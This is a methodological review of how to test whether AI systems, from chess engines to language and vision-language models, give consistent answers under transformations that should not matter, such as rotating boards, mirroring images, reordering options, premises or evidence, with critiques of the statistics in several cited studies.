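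Lowering the temperature can also change the average score, so the test may no longer describe the system people use. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) advises against adjusting the temperature to reduce noise. Averaging over several runs at the normal setting is better. The control should also use the same interface as the test. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4 Thinking's test–retest reliability (the consistency of its repeated answers) on one benchmark of ambiguous pronouns was 95.9% through the programming interface and 77.5% through the chat window.

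### Metrics that look bad by construction

Worst-case accuracy falls as the number of versions rises, even if the transformation has no effect. A model with an independent 90% chance of success on every attempt gets all four versions right with probability 0.9⁴, or 66%, and all ten right with probability 35%. Sending the original four times would also give 66%, which is the baseline for the result on four different versions.

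The same arithmetic complicates comparisons between benchmarks. Liu and colleagues tested each question in as many orders as it had options. OpenAI's Decisions API, a service for choosing among listed options, kept 97.8% of its average accuracy in the worst case with 4 options, but only 44.2% with 151. Most of this fall may come from testing more orders, not from greater sensitivity to order. A model that errs on a random 0.5% of orders, however long the list, would keep 98.5% over 4 orders and 47% over 151. Testing the same number of orders at each length would show whether sensitivity rises with the number of options. A sample of orders can also understate sensitivity. As Liu and colleagues point out, it gives only an upper limit on worst-case accuracy over all orders, because an untested order might still produce a mistake.

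The capability-loss rate has a subtler bias, because it counts only items the model solved in their original form. Suppose a model has an 80% chance of solving each of 400 items, and the transformation has no effect. The model solves about 320 originals but misses the variants of about 64 of those, so it seems to have lost 20% of its capability. It also solves the variants of about 64 of the 80 originals it missed, so its overall accuracy stays at 80%. The apparent loss arises because the 320 selected items include some the model solved by luck, so its second result on that group is bound to look worse.

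Chance can account for surprisingly large losses. When Hao, Zhai and Wan (2025), in *An Investigation of Robustness of LLMs in Mathematical Reasoning*, gave variables descriptive names, accuracy barely changed, but the capability-loss rate across 18 models was 30%. They argue that this measure is useful because it considers only problems a model can solve. However, their main experiment ran each problem only once, and a single success does not establish that a model can solve a problem.

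The remedy is to select items on one run and measure on another. In our worked example, suppose the 64 flips between two runs of the original are half losses and half gains. Then 32 of the 300 items solved the first time fail on the rerun, a loss of 10.7% with no transformation. That leaves 2.6 points of the 13.3% loss to explain.

Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, report larger failures when they look only at questions answered correctly in their original form, and the same caution applies. They also find that models often answer at least one paraphrase of a question correctly, and they take this as a sign that the models have the knowledge but retrieve it inconsistently. Counting a success on any paraphrase favours the model, because someone guessing at random among four options has a 68% chance of being right at least once in four attempts. The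 inference is safer for open questions, where lucky guesses are rarer.

### Error bars and repeated testing

Answers to different versions of the same item are not independent evidence. A model that answers 400 items in four versions each gives 1,600 answers, but four answers about one chemical reaction are much weaker evidence of its knowledge of chemistry than answers about four reactions. Treating all 1,600 as independent would give an accuracy of 74% a margin of error of about 2.2 points. If the model always got all four versions of an item right or all four wrong, the correct margin would be 4.3 points.

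The usual solution is a *bootstrap* over whole items. The tester draws 400 items at random from the 400, allowing repeats, and keeps every version and rerun of each item drawn. The tester then recalculates the metric and repeats the process thousands of times. The middle 95% of the results form the interval. Hanna and Feng use 10,000 such draws. Where several questions share a passage, the tester should draw passages instead of questions. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) also tests the analysis itself by applying it to two samples from the same model. If the analysis finds a difference between them more often than its error rate allows, the procedure is faulty.

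More runs and more items reduce different kinds of uncertainty. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates the noise from random answers from the noise that comes from the choice of questions:

total variance = data variance + prediction variance

Averaging R independent runs divides the prediction variance by R but does not change the data variance. Wang illustrates the gain with HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. An ordinary comparison of two models' scores can detect a difference of about 11 points or more. Comparing them problem by problem lowers this threshold to 8, and also averaging over many runs lowers it to between 2 and 4. The same method suits a symmetry test, where each variant is already paired with its original.

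Testing more transformations makes it more likely that at least one will appear to matter by chance. At a 5% threshold, twenty independent tests of transformations that have no effect have a 64% chance of producing at least one "significant" result. Yang and colleagues reanalysed 120 comparisons from an earlier study of medical advice and found five significant effects, fewer than the six or so that a 5% threshold would produce by chance.

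Holm's correction deals with this by ranking the p-values. With m tests, the smallest must be below 0.05/m, the next below 0.05/(m − 1), and so on until one fails. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) makes a similar case for leaderboards, where the number of tests grows quickly when every pair of models is compared. More simply, Khan and L set a stricter threshold of 1% and a minimum effect of five points before seeing the results of their repairs. Whatever the rule, a tester who searches twenty transformations for the worst one should measure it again on fresh items, since the largest of twenty estimates is usually too large.

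### When a test has little chance of finding anything

When a model answers almost every item correctly, few items can change between right and wrong across the two versions. If it scores 98% on both, at most 4% of items can change. An exact McNemar test needs at least six such changes to reach p < 0.05, and if there are only six, all must be in the same direction. On a set of 77 official LSAT questions, GPT-5 missed one in the original order and two after shuffling. The test gave p = 1.0, but with so few errors it could have detected only a very large effect.

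Tamba (2026), in *Position Bias is Hidden Behind Ceiling Effects*, looked for the accuracy range in which such tests work, using 24,000 queries to four models and every possible order of the options. Position bias was detectable only when a model's accuracy was between roughly 60% and 95%. Below that range, other difficulties obscured the bias, and above it the models made too few errors to analyse. The leading models all score above the range on MMLU, a standard set of general-knowledge questions, so Tamba argues that the absence of a signal for them means "not measurable, not unbiased". A larger sample or a stronger bias would move the limits of this range.

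Individual items have floors and ceilings too. *Beyond the Mean* (2026) compares successive versions of small models on 2,000 questions. Because the answers were always right or always wrong, 52% of the questions were unusable for one pair of models and 67% for another. Harder questions help when the answers are always right, and easier ones help when they are always wrong. Testers can also compare the system's probabilities if they have access to them. Yang and colleagues give the example of a model whose probability for "yes" falls from 0.95 to 0.85. The flip rate misses this change because the answer is still "yes", but comparing the probabilities detects it.

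A system that passes every trial may still have a nonzero failure rate. If the true failure rate is r, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − r)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives r ≈ 3/n, the highest rate still reasonably compatible with the result. After 300 trials without a failure, the rate could still be about 1%. A tester needs about 30,000 trials without a failure to rule out a rate above one in 10,000. The trials must be independent, so four versions each of 75 questions do not count as 300 trials, and the rule covers only inputs like those in the sample.

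### What to put in the report

- The transformation, the reason for believing it preserves the right answer, and the false-alarm rate from an audit.
- The exact model, the date, the route of access, the temperature and the number of runs.
- The number of items and versions, how the tester chose them, and how many items were excluded and why.
- All four counts from the two-by-two table, so that readers can calculate whichever metric they prefer.
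- The formula for the flip rate, with the rerun rates for the original and the variant beside the main result.
- Confidence intervals from resampling whole items, and the number of tests run, including those that found nothing.
- The accuracy on each version and the smallest effect the test could have detected.
- A conclusion that fits the interval. For the worked table, "we found no clear loss of accuracy, but cannot exclude one of six points" is fair, and "the model is robust to this change" is not.

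## Mirroring and rotating boards and images

Fluri and colleagues tested how well Leela Chess Zero respects the symmetries of chess, using 600,000 positions.

Leela combines a neural network with a search. According to Lc0's *Alphazero Primer*, part of the program's documentation, the network estimates the result of a position on a scale from −1 (the player to move loses) through 0 (a draw) to 1 (a win). The search follows promising moves, applies the network to the resulting positions, and averages the estimates. Fluri and colleagues let it examine 400 positions, or *nodes*, before giving a score, which is enough for superhuman play. They also turned off parallel computation so that running the same position twice would give practically the same score.

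They tested the colour swap on 400,000 middlegame positions from a database of master games. Rotations and reflections need boards without pawns or castling rights, which are rare in master games, so they generated 200,000 at random and gave both sides the same four pieces. They transformed each board seven times and recorded the largest difference in score. They then repeated both tests on Stockfish, which uses a different kind of search, in the version with a small neural network.

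| Difference in score | Leela, rotated or reflected | Leela, colour-swapped | Stockfish, rotated or reflected | Stockfish, colour-swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over 0.05 | 20.2% | 0.4% | 7.5% | 25.0% |
| Over 0.1 | 6.1% | 0.07% | 5.6% | 15.3% |
| Over 0.25 | 0.6% | 0.01% | 3.6% | 4.7% |
| Over 0.5 | 0.09% | under 0.01% | 1.8% | 0.9% |
| Over 0.75 | 0.02% | 0% | 0.8% | 0.2% |

Most of Leela's differences were small. A difference of 0.05 means only that one of the two scores is off by at least 0.025, on a scale where a win and a loss are 2 apart. The difference exceeded 0.5 on about 180 of the 200,000 boards. In the published examples, rotating or mirroring the board changed the current player's winning chances by up to 69%.

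Fluri and colleagues also checked a relation that is not a symmetry: the evaluation should stay about the same after a player makes the best move. In one position from a master game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended moving a rook to e8. After that move, Leela put Black's chance at 0%, because the move gave White a chance to force checkmate.

### Why rotation caused more failures than the colour swap

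Leela's network receives almost the same input for a position and its colour-swapped version. The input consists of 112 *planes*, each a grid with one number per square. According to the code of lczerolens, an independent library for studying Leela's networks, the first planes mark the pieces of the player to move, whichever colour they are, and the next ones mark the opponent's. When Black is to move, the code also flips the board top to bottom. Two positions that differ by a colour swap therefore produce the same numbers in every plane except the one that records whether Black is to move.

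A reply in the Leela forum thread *Input planes for neural network* (2020) also says that the networks always train from White's perspective, and *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (Monroe, 2024) describes the same flip in a later Leela network. If the network that Fluri and colleagues tested used this layout, its 0.4% failure rate is poor evidence that Leela *learned* to ignore colour, because the network received almost the same input both times. The few failures presumably come from the one plane that differs or from details of the search.

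The developers could not treat rotation the same way, because rotating a board with pawns changes the game. Leela had to learn from its training games that orientation doesn't matter once the pawns are gone, and positions without pawns are rare in ordinary play.

Fluri and colleagues' counting method also widened the contrast. A rotated board counted as a failure if any of its seven transformations produced a large gap, whereas a colour-swapped board had only one transformation. If they compared each transformed board with the original, the average failure rate per transformation was at least 20.2% / 7, or 2.9%. That is still seven times the colour-swap rate, so the counting method explains only part of the difference.

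The colour swap and the rotations were also tested on different kinds of positions. The colour swap used middlegames from human play with at least ten pieces on the board, while the rotations used random arrangements of eight pieces. The network has probably seen such arrangements much less often, and a piece in them may be open to immediate capture. Testing the colour swap on the 200,000 pawnless boards used for the rotations would show how much of the contrast comes from the transformation rather than the positions.

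The positions do not fully explain the results, because on the same two sets of boards Stockfish showed the opposite pattern to Leela for small gaps, which were more common after a colour swap (25.0%) than after a rotation or reflection (7.5%). Gaps over 0.5 were more common after a rotation or reflection. Fluri and colleagues warn against comparing the two engines' numbers directly, because Stockfish reports a certain win once it is confident enough, while Leela does so only when it has found a forced checkmate. Rounding confident scores up to certainty can hide small disagreements and enlarge others.

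Stockfish's gaps may arise largely in its search. In the forum thread *How to understand 'perspective' in NNUE nets?*, a programmer says Stockfish's type of neural network must give colour-swapped positions equal scores. If that was true of the tested version, the network alone could not have caused a 25% failure rate. A forum post is weak evidence, but another experiment by Fluri and colleagues supports the idea. They replaced the neural network with hand-written evaluation rules and ran Stockfish first with about 4.1 million nodes, then with 81,000. Failures over 0.05 rose from 3.7% to 25.9% for rotations and reflections, and from 16.4% to 25.8% for colour swaps. Both runs used the same evaluation rules, so the shorter search must have caused the increase.

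### More search, and a search for failures

More search also made Leela more consistent, though Fluri and colleagues measured this in detail only for recommended moves. Leela's score changed by more than 0.05 after its own recommended move in 53.9% of positions with a single node, 19.5% with 400 nodes and 6.5% with 3,200. The eightfold increase from 400 to 3,200 nodes cut these failures by a factor of three and larger ones by a factor of up to 6.6. The relationship between search and failure rate was close to a straight line on logarithmic scales. If it continued, each further threefold reduction in failures above 0.05 would take another eightfold increase in search.

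Random sampling is an inefficient way to find severe failures, so Fluri and colleagues also searched for them with a *genetic algorithm*. It started with 1,000 random boards and measured how much rotating each one by 180° changed its score. It kept the boards with the largest changes, combined pairs of them by exchanging pieces, made small random edits, and repeated the process for up to 20 generations. Leela searched 1,600 nodes for each score in this experiment.

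Out of 50,000 boards, the guided search found a gap over 0.75 on 0.09% (about 45 boards), compared with 0.01% (about five) for random sampling. The paper's statement that the method finds up to nine times more failures is based on these percentages. Two repeats gave 0.2% and 0.08%. The guided search found fewer *small* failures, with gaps over 0.05 on 8.9% of boards compared with 15.0% for random sampling, because it concentrated on boards that were already bad.

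A tester should use random sampling to estimate how often failures occur in a given population of positions, and guided search to find out how bad they can get. The success rate of guided search does not estimate how often a user would meet a failure. The algorithm also makes new boards out of old ones, so some of the 45 may be variations on the same weakness. The 15.0% figure also bears on the contrast with the colour swap. If the random baseline used only the 180° rotation, as a fair comparison would require, then a single transformation produced nearly as many small gaps as seven had with a quarter of the search. The counting would then explain little of that contrast.

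### Finding the wrong answer with a tablebase

When an engine gives conflicting scores to equivalent positions with few pieces, a tester can look up the true result in an *endgame tablebase*. This is a database that gives the result of every position with few pieces, assuming both sides play perfectly. Public tablebases cover positions with up to seven pieces, including kings.

Suppose an engine scores a pawnless position at 0.6 and its rotated version at −0.2. If the tablebase gives a win for the player to move, the second score is worse. If it gives a draw, the first score is off by 0.6 and the second by 0.2. Fluri and colleagues could not have looked up their synthetic boards directly, because each had eight pieces and the tablebases cover at most seven. A single capture would leave seven pieces, so a tester could still look up many of the positions that follow from such a board.

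*On the Road to Perfection?* (Haque, Wei and Müller, 2022) used tablebases to check Leela's moves in nine types of endgame with three or four pieces. A move counted as a mistake if it turned a win into a draw or loss, or a draw into a loss. With 400 simulations per move, a strong version of Leela made no mistakes in the three-piece endgames. When each side had a king and one pawn, it made 423 mistakes in 4.7 million positions. Without search, its network made 20,884 mistakes in the same positions.

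These results do not show whether Leela was consistent across symmetrical positions, because Haque and colleagues treated such positions as equivalent and tested only one from each set. They list a check of symmetrical positions as future work. A simple test would run Leela on all eight orientations of pawnless positions with seven pieces or fewer and compare each answer with the table. If errors clustered in certain orientations, the test would show which ones Leela handles worst.

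Haque and colleagues found some evidence that unfamiliar positions cause errors. They grouped positions by how many moves it takes to force checkmate, and the network without search generally made more errors in groups with fewer positions. Leela learns by playing against itself, so its training probably included fewer positions of the rarer kinds. But the researchers did not count how often each kind occurred in the training games, and whatever makes a group small may also make its positions hard.

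### Language models on rotated boards

Song and colleagues gave six language models about 3,000 chess positions as text and asked for scores in *centipawns*, or hundredths of a pawn. A score of +100 means White is ahead by about the value of one pawn. The usual notation lists the pieces rank by rank, so rotating the board by 180° reverses the order of the whole list. The models were from 2025, and newer ones have since replaced all of them.

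The first three numeric columns below give the average gap between a model's scores for the original and transformed positions. The last column gives the average gap between the model's scores and Stockfish's.

| Model | Rotation | Left–right mirror | Colour swap | Distance from Stockfish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 627 | 196 | 199 | 330 |
| Kimi K2 Turbo | 726 | 95 | 368 | 394 |
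| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 855 | 747 | 777 | 595 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 997 | 235 | 254 | 443 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 1,047 | 517 | 786 | 736 |
| GPT-5.1 | 2,531 | 181 | 217 | 362 |

Song and colleagues' main finding, that GPT-5.1's error rose by more than 600% under rotation, compares two different measures. The starting figure of about 362 is a distance from Stockfish, while the 2,531 under rotation is a gap between two of the model's own answers, so the percentage has no clear meaning. It would be fairer to compare GPT-5.1's rotation gap with its gaps of 181 and 217 for the other two transformations.

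The paper also describes Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Kimi K2 Turbo as highly consistent under every transformation. They had the smallest rotation gaps, but a gap of 627 centipawns is worth more than six pawns, and the paper's own limit for an acceptable difference under rotation is 50 centipawns. All six models far exceeded that limit.

Averages like these can also depend on a few extreme answers. Some models gave scores in the thousands or tens of thousands to positions they rated as won. If a model gave identical scores to eleven pairs out of twelve and differed by 30,000 on the other, its average gap would be 2,500, almost the same as GPT-5.1's. Song and colleagues do not publish the median gap, which would show whether GPT-5.1 was usually inconsistent or occasionally gave enormous scores.

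The study's design casts doubt on their explanation that GPT-5.1 memorised familiar positions and recognises them by the names of their squares. They created the positions for the rotation test by playing 60 to 150 random moves until no pawns remained, so that the models would not have seen them before. The original boards were therefore nearly as unfamiliar as the rotated ones. A left–right mirror also changes the name of every occupied square, yet GPT-5.1's gap for that transformation was the second smallest of the six.

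A simpler possibility is that pawnless positions produce larger gaps whatever the transformation. With few pieces left, one side is often completely winning, and a model that gets the result wrong may be off by thousands of centipawns. The study by Fluri and colleagues also does not separate the effect of rotation from the effect of the positions, because only the rotation tests needed pawnless boards.

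The ground truth is also questionable. The paper's example of a valid rotation has a white king and rook against a lone black king, with Stockfish scores of +250 and +248. White can force checkmate in that endgame, so a score of about two and a half pawns understates White's advantage. The paper also gives Stockfish's search depth as 10 in one place and 20 in another. It lists agreement with endgame tablebases among its measures but does not report the results.

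One of the paper's main examples of failure is partly a scoring mistake. In the original position, White can capture the black queen without losing anything in return, and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored it +8,500. After a colour swap, Black can capture the white queen, and Gemini scored the position −30,000. Scores from White's side should change sign after a colour swap, as the paper's method section explains, but the paper treats the sign change as a collapse and counts a gap of 38,500. Under its own rule the gap is 21,500, and Gemini identified the winning side correctly both times.

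Song and colleagues say they used identical prompts for both versions of each position, but they do not print the prompts, give the temperature or report a rerun control. They turned off extended reasoning for Grok because it was slow and expensive, and do not say how much reasoning they allowed the other models. One passage describes four orientations, but another describes only a 180° turn. Their mirror test also has the castling fault described earlier.

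Rotation produced the largest gap for all six models, but this only hints that rotation itself was responsible. A tester could check by applying all three transformations to the same pawnless boards with at most seven pieces. Each model would answer "win", "draw" or "loss" several times for every version, and a tablebase would supply the right answer. Limiting the models to these three answers would also stop a few huge scores from dominating the result.

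### Images, handedness and text

Images have fewer exact symmetries than chess boards. A mirrored photograph of a dog still shows a dog, but a mirrored left shoe looks like a right shoe, and a mirrored chest X-ray appears to show a patient whose heart is on the wrong side. A rotated 6 may become a 9. Whether a transformation is valid depends on the image and the question. If a picture shows a cup to the left of a plate, mirroring it should change the answer to "Is the cup on the left?" but not the answer to "How many cups are there?"

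Asking both kinds of question about each flipped image makes the test stronger. A model that always answers "left" would pass a test that only checked for unchanged answers, but it would fail the left–right questions, where the answer should change when the image is flipped.

*Where Do Vision-Language Models Get Left and Right?* (2026) examines this ability in three families of models that take both images and text. These models divide an image into small patches, process them in a vision encoder and pass the result to a language model. Both parts use *position codes*, numbers that record where each patch sits in the image. The experiment mirrored the horizontal codes in one part at a time, without changing the image.

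In one run, Qwen2.5-VL-7B received each image as a video of four identical frames. Mirroring the codes in the vision encoder reversed 96 of 100 left–right answers, while mirroring them in the language model reversed none. With ordinary still images, the edit to the vision encoder reversed 97 of the same 100. These answers depended on where the objects were and on the encoder's record of their positions. When asked to mark an object's location with a box, the models also usually gave the same box as for an image that had actually been flipped.

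The edit was not equivalent to flipping the picture, however. On 788 counting questions, it lowered the accuracy of two Qwen2.5-VL models by 15.6 and 18.3 points, although a mirrored scene contains the same number of objects. This is likely because the edit moves the patches to mirrored positions without reflecting the image inside each one. The study's conclusions are therefore limited to spatial relations and locations. Flipping the actual pictures is a better test for anyone who only wants to know whether a model handles mirrored ones.

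Text needs more care, because mirroring usually makes it unreadable and rotation can turn one string into another. Rotating the lowercase word "pun" by 180° gives "und", because the letters reverse order, p becomes d, u becomes n, and n becomes u. *Readable Yet Unpredictable* (2026) tests whether models can predict such changes by showing them upright text and asking what it would read if the image were turned upside down.

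Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small model, almost never succeeded. Its accuracy was 0.29% with the basic prompt, 1.75% with a prompt that told it to read the string before rotating it, and zero with three others. One of those three explained that the characters reverse their order and each appears as its rotated counterpart. Poor wording is therefore unlikely to have caused the failure.

These scores do not establish that the model lacks a sense of rotation, because the task also requires it to reverse a string and replace each letter, which a small model may be unable to do even without a picture. A tester could check this by giving the model the string as plain text, with a list of the letter replacements, and asking for the same result. If the model still fails, handling the letters is at least part of the difficulty.

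## Changing the order of options, premises and evidence

Multiple-choice questions have a symmetry that is easy to test, because their options can normally appear in any order. A tester asks the same question with the options in several orders and checks whether the model picks the same option each time, whatever its letter. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (Ok, Park and Lee, 2026) gives an example in which Phi-3-mini, a small model, was asked which type of energy a radiator gives off.

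| Options shown as A, B, C, D | Letter chosen | Option chosen |
|---|---|---|
| heat, light, solar, electrical | A | heat |
| electrical, heat, light, solar | A | electrical |
| solar, electrical, heat, light | A | solar |
| light, solar, electrical, heat | A | light |

A tester who compared option letters would record perfect consistency, although the model gave four different answers. A benchmark that used only the first order would count the question as solved.

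The orders in the table are *cyclic rotations*. Each one moves every option in the previous order down one place and puts the last option at the top. Four options have 24 possible orders but only four rotations, and ten options have 3,628,800 but only ten. Rotations are an efficient sample because, across the full set, every option appears in every position exactly once.

Testing only the four rotations of the options misses some flips. Ok and colleagues ran eight models on all 24 orders and found that, on average, the answer changed on 37.7% of questions across the four rotations and on 47.2% across the full set. The two rates ranked the results almost identically, so rotations are enough for comparing models, but they are weaker evidence about a single question. When a model's answer to a question stayed the same in all four rotations, it still changed in another balanced set of four orders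 about one time in ten.

### Position or label

A model that keeps answering A may favour the letter A or the first place in the list. Rotation cannot separate these causes, because the first option is always labelled A. Two other changes can:

- **Change the labels but not the order.** Label the options D, C, B, A from top to bottom. A model that favours the letter A switches to the last option, while a model that favours first place keeps its choice.
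- **Change the order but let each option keep its label.** A model that favours the letter A now keeps its choice, while a model that favours first place switches.

Researchers disagree about which cause matters more. Chujie Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, attributed the bias mainly to the letters. According to Hanna and Feng, removing the letters in that study reduced the bias but usually lowered accuracy too. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, cites one study that found a preference for A in 43 models and another that found a preference for later options. It concludes that the size of the bias is well established but its direction is not. The preference for A persisted when the researchers randomised the options, but if A still came first, the models could have been favouring either the letter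 or the first position.

The order of options can affect a model's answers even when the options have no letters. Laya, a small decision model, scores unlabeled options instead of writing a letter. When Khan and L reordered the options of 951 questions, Laya changed its answer on 25.8% of them. Its accuracy differed by 10.1 points between questions with the right option first and questions with it last. A comment in Laya's code describes a simpler test, in which five identical options received different scores that only their positions could have caused.

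### How a bias can disappear while the flips remain

Hanna and Feng tested four small models on 1,140 MMLU questions, 20 from each of its 57 subjects, and on the 1,172 school science questions in the ARC-Challenge test set. The table counts flips across all rotations, and the spread is again the standard deviation of accuracy across positions, in percentage points.

| Model | MMLU accuracy | MMLU flip rate | MMLU spread | ARC accuracy | ARC flip rate |
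|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 81.8% | 20.3% | 2.0 | 95.8% | 6.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 84.5% | 22.5% | 0.4 | 94.5% | 8.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 74.3% | 31.2% | 2.3 | 89.4% | 14.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 59.1% | 54.7% | 5.6 | 77.2% | 30.0% |

Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its answer on more than a fifth of the MMLU questions, but it did about equally well whatever position the right answer was in. Llama showed the same pattern when told to reason before answering. Its spread fell from 5.56 to 0.81, while its flip rate barely changed.

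For example, suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly in every rotation, and on each of the other 40 it gives the same letter whatever the order. If that letter is always A, the model scores 100% when the right answer is at A and 60% when it is at B, C or D. If each of the four letters is the fixed answer to ten of the 40 questions, the model scores 70% in every position. The flip rate is 40% in both cases, but the spread is 17.3 points in the first and zero in the second.

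Ok and colleagues prove the general rule for rotations:

spread = flip rate × spread among the questions that flip

If a model's answer to a question is stable, it is right or wrong in every position, so that question cannot make accuracy differ between positions. Dividing Llama's spread by its flip rate gives about 10.2 points without reasoning and 1.5 points with reasoning, so almost all of the fall in its spread came from this ratio rather than the flip rate.

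Chance may account for some of those flips. Hanna and Feng set the temperature to 0, but they note that hosted models can still vary, and they repeated only 100 questions per benchmark, without repeating the full set of rotations. Reasoning lowered GPT-4.1 mini's flip rate on MMLU by 7.2 points and raised its accuracy by 7.3 points, but it raised Qwen's flip rate by 2.5 points.

### Options that refer to other options

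Questions answered by "all of the above" can make a model look biased against option D, because 37 of the 41 such questions in Hanna and Feng's sample list that option last. Hanna and Feng found this problem while using a method that could not have had a position bias, since it showed the model one option at a time and asked for a score from 0 to 100. The model could not see the other options, so it had little basis for scoring "all of the above".

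Rotation removes this problem but creates a new one, since "all of the above" has nothing above it when it moves to the top. In Hanna and Feng's MMLU sample, 78 questions had such an option, and the flip rates appear to include them. Even if all 78 flipped for this reason, they would account for only 6.8 percentage points of GPT-4.1 mini's 20.3% flip rate, so most of its flips need another explanation. A tester can reword the option as "all of the other options", or keep it last and reorder the rest. An option such as "both A and C" needs new letters whenever the options move.

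Reordering also cannot detect options that reveal the right answer without the question. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) gave three models only the options from legal exam questions. To rule out position bias, it took 400 items and placed the right answer in each of the four positions in turn. The average success rate stayed within 2.2 points of the rate in the original order. Where the models beat chance, they must have used something in the options themselves, which shuffling does not remove.

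### How large the effect is in stronger models

In early work that *GYROval* cites, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka found that reordering the options could reduce performance by 13% to 75%. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, shuffling the options had no meaningful effect on the accuracy of the eight reasoning models, but accuracy can stay the same if as many answers change from right to wrong as from wrong to right.

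Ok and colleagues tested three newer OpenAI models on 535 MMLU questions and asked for one-letter replies. They used the four rotations and reran the original order as a control.

| Model | Answer changed across four rotations | Two runs of the same order disagreed | Two different orders disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 3.6% | 1.7% | 1.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 11.6% | 6.2% | 6.7% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 34.2% | 16.8% | 21.0% |

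Four runs have more chances to disagree than two, which helps explain why all three models look sensitive to order in the first column. If slips are rare and random, the disagreement rate over four runs is about double the rate over two, which is close to the results for GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-5.6 Terra. Reordering changed clearly more answers than repetition only for GPT-6 Luna. The other two may still have a small order effect, since 1.7% of 535 questions is only about nine.

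High accuracy also limits how often a model can flip, because every flip includes at least one wrong answer. For K options and K rotations, the limit is:

flip rate ≤ K × (1 − accuracy)

A model with 98% accuracy on four-option questions can therefore flip on at most 8% of them. Ok and colleagues also tested 41 openly available models on 12 benchmarks and found that flip rates closely tracked accuracy, with more accurate models flipping less often. Flips were concentrated on questions where the model gave its two leading options similar probabilities. A low flip rate on an easy benchmark may therefore be a poor guide to the flip rate on harder decisions, where the options are closer.

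*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) suggests that order can still matter a great deal in such decisions. It gave Claude, Gemini and GPT models nuclear-policy scenarios and randomised the order of the options on every run. In one set of two-option questions, the GPT model chose the second option in 61.8% of 6,704 answers, so an option was 23.6 percentage points more likely to be chosen when it came second. The gap was 9.3 points for Claude and close to zero for Gemini. In another set of two-option questions, all three models chose the two positions almost equally often, so the effect depends on the questions as well as the model.

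On benchmarks with at least three options, moving all the right answers from the least favourable letter to the most favourable one raised the openly available models' accuracy by an average of 16.7 points. For 15.4% of pairs of models, the rotation of the options determined which model scored higher on a benchmark.

The result also applies only to the exact copy of the model under test. People often store a model's parameters with fewer bits so that it needs less memory. When Khan and colleagues rounded the parameters of Qwen3-0.6B to four bits, the share of pairs of orders that produced different answers rose from 42% to 64%, and accuracy fell from 49% to 35%. The two copies also often differed in which questions flipped most. Rounding to six bits did not cause this damage, and 40% of pairs produced different answers.

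### The order of premises

A tester can often reorder the facts in a reasoning problem too. "Ann is older than Bob" and "Bob is older than Carl" imply that Ann is older than Carl, whichever comes first. The tester has to leave a sentence in place if it depends on an earlier one, for instance through "he" or "then".

*Premise Order Matters in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2024), an early study by Xinyun Chen and colleagues, found that models of the time did best when the premises appeared in the order in which a proof would use them. Other orders could reduce performance by more than 30%.

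Among newer work, de Zarzà, de Curtò and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Invariance in Agentic AI*, included premise order in a wider test of seven openly available models. They took 19 problems from subjects such as physics, economics and statistics, and gave each model eight versions of every problem:

- the original
- a paraphrase
- the facts in a different order
- a longer version
- a shorter version
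- an academic setting
- a business setting
- a version with a contrasting scenario added

Each model answered each version once, at a temperature of 0.7. A small language model then scored how similar each answer's text was to a reference solution, with a maximum score of 1. De Zarzà and colleagues counted an answer as stable if its score was within 0.05 of the score for the original problem.

| Model | Average score | Stable answers | Average size of change |
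|---|---|---|---|
| Hermes-4-70B | 0.667 | 50.7% | 0.086 |
| Hermes-4-405B | 0.618 | 67.1% | 0.109 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 0.529 | 69.7% | 0.072 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.514 | 79.6% | 0.049 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.470 | 67.1% | 0.107 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.445 | 27.0% | 0.211 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.441 | 64.5% | 0.143 |

Reordering the facts lowered the average score by 0.171 for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.270 for gpt-oss-20b, but changed it by less than 0.05 for Qwen3-30B-A3B. The contrasting scenario lowered every model's score, by up to 0.449. But it was a stress test, and de Zarzà and colleagues acknowledge that it does not strictly preserve the problem's meaning.

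They also conclude that larger models within a family tend to be less stable, but their figures clearly support this only for Qwen3. The larger gpt-oss model was more stable than the smaller one on both measures, and each of the two Hermes models was more stable on one measure.

The scoring method is a more serious limitation. Two solutions that share most of their wording can get similar scores even if one ends with the wrong number, and a correct solution in different words can score lower. The scores therefore measure how much the text changed, which is a poor proxy for correctness. The 1,024-token response limit may also have cut off responses from models that reason at length, such as DeepSeek-R1.

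The study also did not rerun identical prompts as a control, although answers can vary widely by chance at a temperature of 0.7. The stability percentages seem to include the original versions, since all seven correspond to whole numbers out of 152, or 19 problems times eight versions. If each original was compared only with itself, it passed automatically. Excluding those 19 passes would lower Qwen3-30B-A3B's figure from 79.6% to 76.7% and gpt-oss-20b's from 27.0% to 16.5%. The results are a reason to test premise order with checked answers and repeated runs, but they do not show how often premise order causes an error.

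### The place of evidence in a prompt

Users often give a model many documents, only one of which contains the answer. To test whether that document's position affects the model's response, a tester keeps the question and the documents the same and moves only the relevant one. The documents must be independent, because in some sets, such as an email thread where a later message corrects an earlier one, changing the order can change the right answer.

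The best-known early result comes from *Lost in the Middle* (2023), by Nelson Liu and colleagues. With 20 documents, GPT-3.5-Turbo answered about 76% of questions correctly when the relevant document came first, 54% when it was tenth and 63% when it was last. It got about 56% right without documents, so evidence in the middle of the prompt did not help. GPT-3.5-Turbo is long out of date, so these figures are not a guide to current models.

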